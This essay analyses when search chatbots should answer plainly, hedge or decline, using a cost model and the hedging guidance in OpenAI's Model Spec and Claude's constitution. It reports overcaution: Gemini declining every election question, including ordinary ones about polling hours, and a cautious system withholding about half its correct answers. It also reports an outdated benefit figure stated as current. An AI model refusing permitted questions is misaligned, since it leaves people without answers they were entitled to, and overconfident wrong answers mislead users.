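A search can settle many questions almost completely, and hedging those answers wastes people's time. If the chatbot is right on 99% of 1,000 questions, plain answers produce ten errors, for a total loss of 1,000 at $L=100$. Qualifying every answer prevents seven of those errors, which reduces the loss by 700, but the checks add 2,000.

Plain answers also make hedges informative. If a chatbot states museum hours flatly and then writes that a ferry "probably isn't running", the reader can tell that the answer about the ferry is less certain.

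An answer can state doubt plainly. For example, "The timetable and the local paper disagree" is more useful than a confident guess or a string of "mights". An answer also stays direct when it includes a condition, such as "in England" for a rule that doesn't cover the whole UK.

The argument for plain answers depends on the chatbot knowing which questions are the easy ones.

### How often chatbots decline to answer

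Products differ widely in how readily they decline to answer, as Copilot and ChatGPT showed in the Tow Center's test. More recently, Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini models tend to cover more, GPT models make fewer errors but are somewhat less complete, and Claude models are more cautious overall. This is a second-hand summary of general tendencies, so it is only a rough guide to any one product.

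Whether a cautious chatbot is better depends on the costs. If it makes $\Delta E$ fewer errors than a bolder one and declines $\Delta N$ more questions, its caution pays when

$$\Delta E \cdot L > \Delta N \cdot s$$

To cut its errors from 25% to 5%, the system simulated by Yona, Geva and Matias had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If the 5% is a share of all questions, then out of every 100 questions it would answer 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, and decline the other 59. It would avoid 20 errors by declining those 59 questions, so its caution would be worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake were about three times the loss from getting no answer. At $s=12$, the loss from a mistake would have to be at least 35 or so. The cautious system is therefore better for a traveller who could be stranded, but worse for someone settling a bet.

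When the pages a search found didn't contain enough information to settle a question, the models tested by Joren and colleagues were still right in 35% to 62% of cases. At $L=100$, all of those rates are below the cut-off of 0.67, so the chatbot should decline to answer. At $L=20$, it should answer with a clear qualification.

A chatbot can also refuse a question because of its subject rather than the evidence, as Gemini often did with election questions in the 2024 test by Simon and colleagues. If a chatbot declines every election question, people who just want to know polling hours have to look elsewhere.

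### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, its formal framework for how its models should behave (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

With the invented penalties and $L=100$, these outcomes score 0, 2, 12, 32 and 100, which gives the same order. With $L=20$, a hedged wrong answer has an average penalty of 8, less than that for no answer. The ranking therefore suits high-stakes questions better than casual ones. It also isn't enough to decide when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it.

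The Spec's rule of thumb is more useful for that. A model should communicate uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does, taking into account how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. These correspond to $1-p$ and $L$.

OpenAI's examples treat needless hedging as a fault. In one example, a user asks for a well-known hash (a string of characters computed from a text). A correct answer hedged with "if I remember correctly" has "minor issues". A wrong hash is a violation with or without a hedge, though it is worse without one. In another example, the reasons for a company's takeover bid are unconfirmed. Stating them as fact is a violation, and so is replying that it is all speculation. The approved answer attributes the explanation to reports and adds that neither company has confirmed it.

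OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty covers search mainly through an example about Paraguay's population. In the approved answer, the assistant searches the web and gives "approximately 6,972,807", citing Worldometer's use of United Nations data. In the rejected answer, it gives 6,109,644 from the 2022 census, which OpenAI says is probably out of date. But the figures are 14% apart, far too much for about three years of ordinary population growth, so the sources probably disagree. The part of the approved answer that OpenAI prints names its source but doesn't mention the disagreement. It also gives seven digits for an estimate, although the same guidance recommends round numbers for uncertain quantities.

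Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*, whose current version dates from January 2026. Fortune (2026) describes the 2023 version as a list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The current version relies more on explanation and judgement than on fixed rules.

Anthropic wants Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning. It also wants Claude to be faithful, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to volunteer information the user would probably want. In the ferry case, that would include the report of a suspension.

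The constitution objects just as firmly to vagueness. It calls deliberately noncommittal answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone, and counts them as a breach of honesty. It rejects "hedge-everything" help and warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. Anthropic also worries about how rigid rules of caution generalise in training. A model taught always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping.

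The two companies give these aims different weight. OpenAI's advice on uncertainty is a "guideline", its lowest level of instruction, which a user or developer can override even by implication. A travel company that asks for short, definite replies could therefore get fewer hedges. Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty, which it wants to work almost like an absolute rule. Companies that build on Claude may have it decline certain questions, but not give false information that could deceive users.

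OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Premises matter for search chatbots because a passenger may ask "When does the Sunday 18:40 arrive?" without asking whether it runs.

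### What the published aims don't guarantee

Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI writes in the Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. OpenAI has built tests for adherence to the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents them as a way to measure the difference between the Spec and the models' behavior.

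Outside tests have found some clear departures from the published aims. Full Fact marked chatbots partly on whether they recognised that their knowledge might be out of date. Claude sometimes gave an outdated asylum payment as the current one, which conveyed more confidence than the evidence supported. Reading the published aims could not have revealed this error, but one error doesn't show how often Claude falls short.

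Product updates can also change how often a chatbot hedges. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, gave more accurate answers and better results from web searches. The update also reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and OpenAI attributed the changes to user feedback. Removing needless caveats is an improvement, but users notice an annoying caveat immediately and may never discover that a missing one would have helped them avoid an error. The announcement includes no figures on whether the remaining caveats fell more often on wrong answers. OpenAI could find out by running the old and new versions on the same questions and comparing how often each hedges its right and wrong answers.

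### Searching again or asking the reader

A chatbot doesn't have to choose an answer from the evidence it already has. Suppose another search costs $c$ and has a probability $r$ of settling the question. It is worth running when

$$r\,(C_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{settled}}) > c$$

where $C_{\text{now}}$ and $C_{\text{settled}}$ are the costs of the best answer before and after the question is settled. At $p=0.69$ and $L=100$, the best answer costs 11.3. If a dated notice from the operator would raise $p$ to 0.98, the cost would fall to 2. With an even chance of finding such a notice, the search is worth up to 4.65. If the chatbot were already 95% sure, the same search would be worth only 0.75.

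The delay is part of $c$, and developers take it seriously. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of one of its ChatGPT models because users preferred faster responses. That is sensible for easy questions, but a few more seconds of waiting matters very little to the ferry passenger compared with being stranded overnight.

To use the extra time well, a system has to recognise which answers need it. Guo and colleagues used the uncertainty marker in a model's reasoning and a probe of its hidden states to decide when to search. On their development questions, the trained system triggered a search for 576 of its 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) for the untrained system. About 83% of the trained system's searches were for wrong answers. The test covered only the decision to search, which is easier than recognising that a convincing page is out of date.

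The chatbot should use the new query to look for evidence that could prove the answer wrong, such as a report of a winter suspension, instead of more copies of the same timetable.

Asking the user helps only if the user has information that isn't on the web. OpenAI wants its models to fill gaps from context or trusted sources first and ask only if uncertainty remains. In its examples, a model asked about colleges in Rochester should answer for Rochester, New York, and state that assumption. If a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name of the medicine, because a guess could be dangerous and the name is printed on the bottle.

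When asked about the ferry, the chatbot can assume the passenger means this Sunday and mention the date in its answer. It shouldn't ask whether the winter service is running, since that is what the passenger wants to know. But if the passenger is already at the terminal and the office is closed, the chatbot could ask whether there is a notice on the door.
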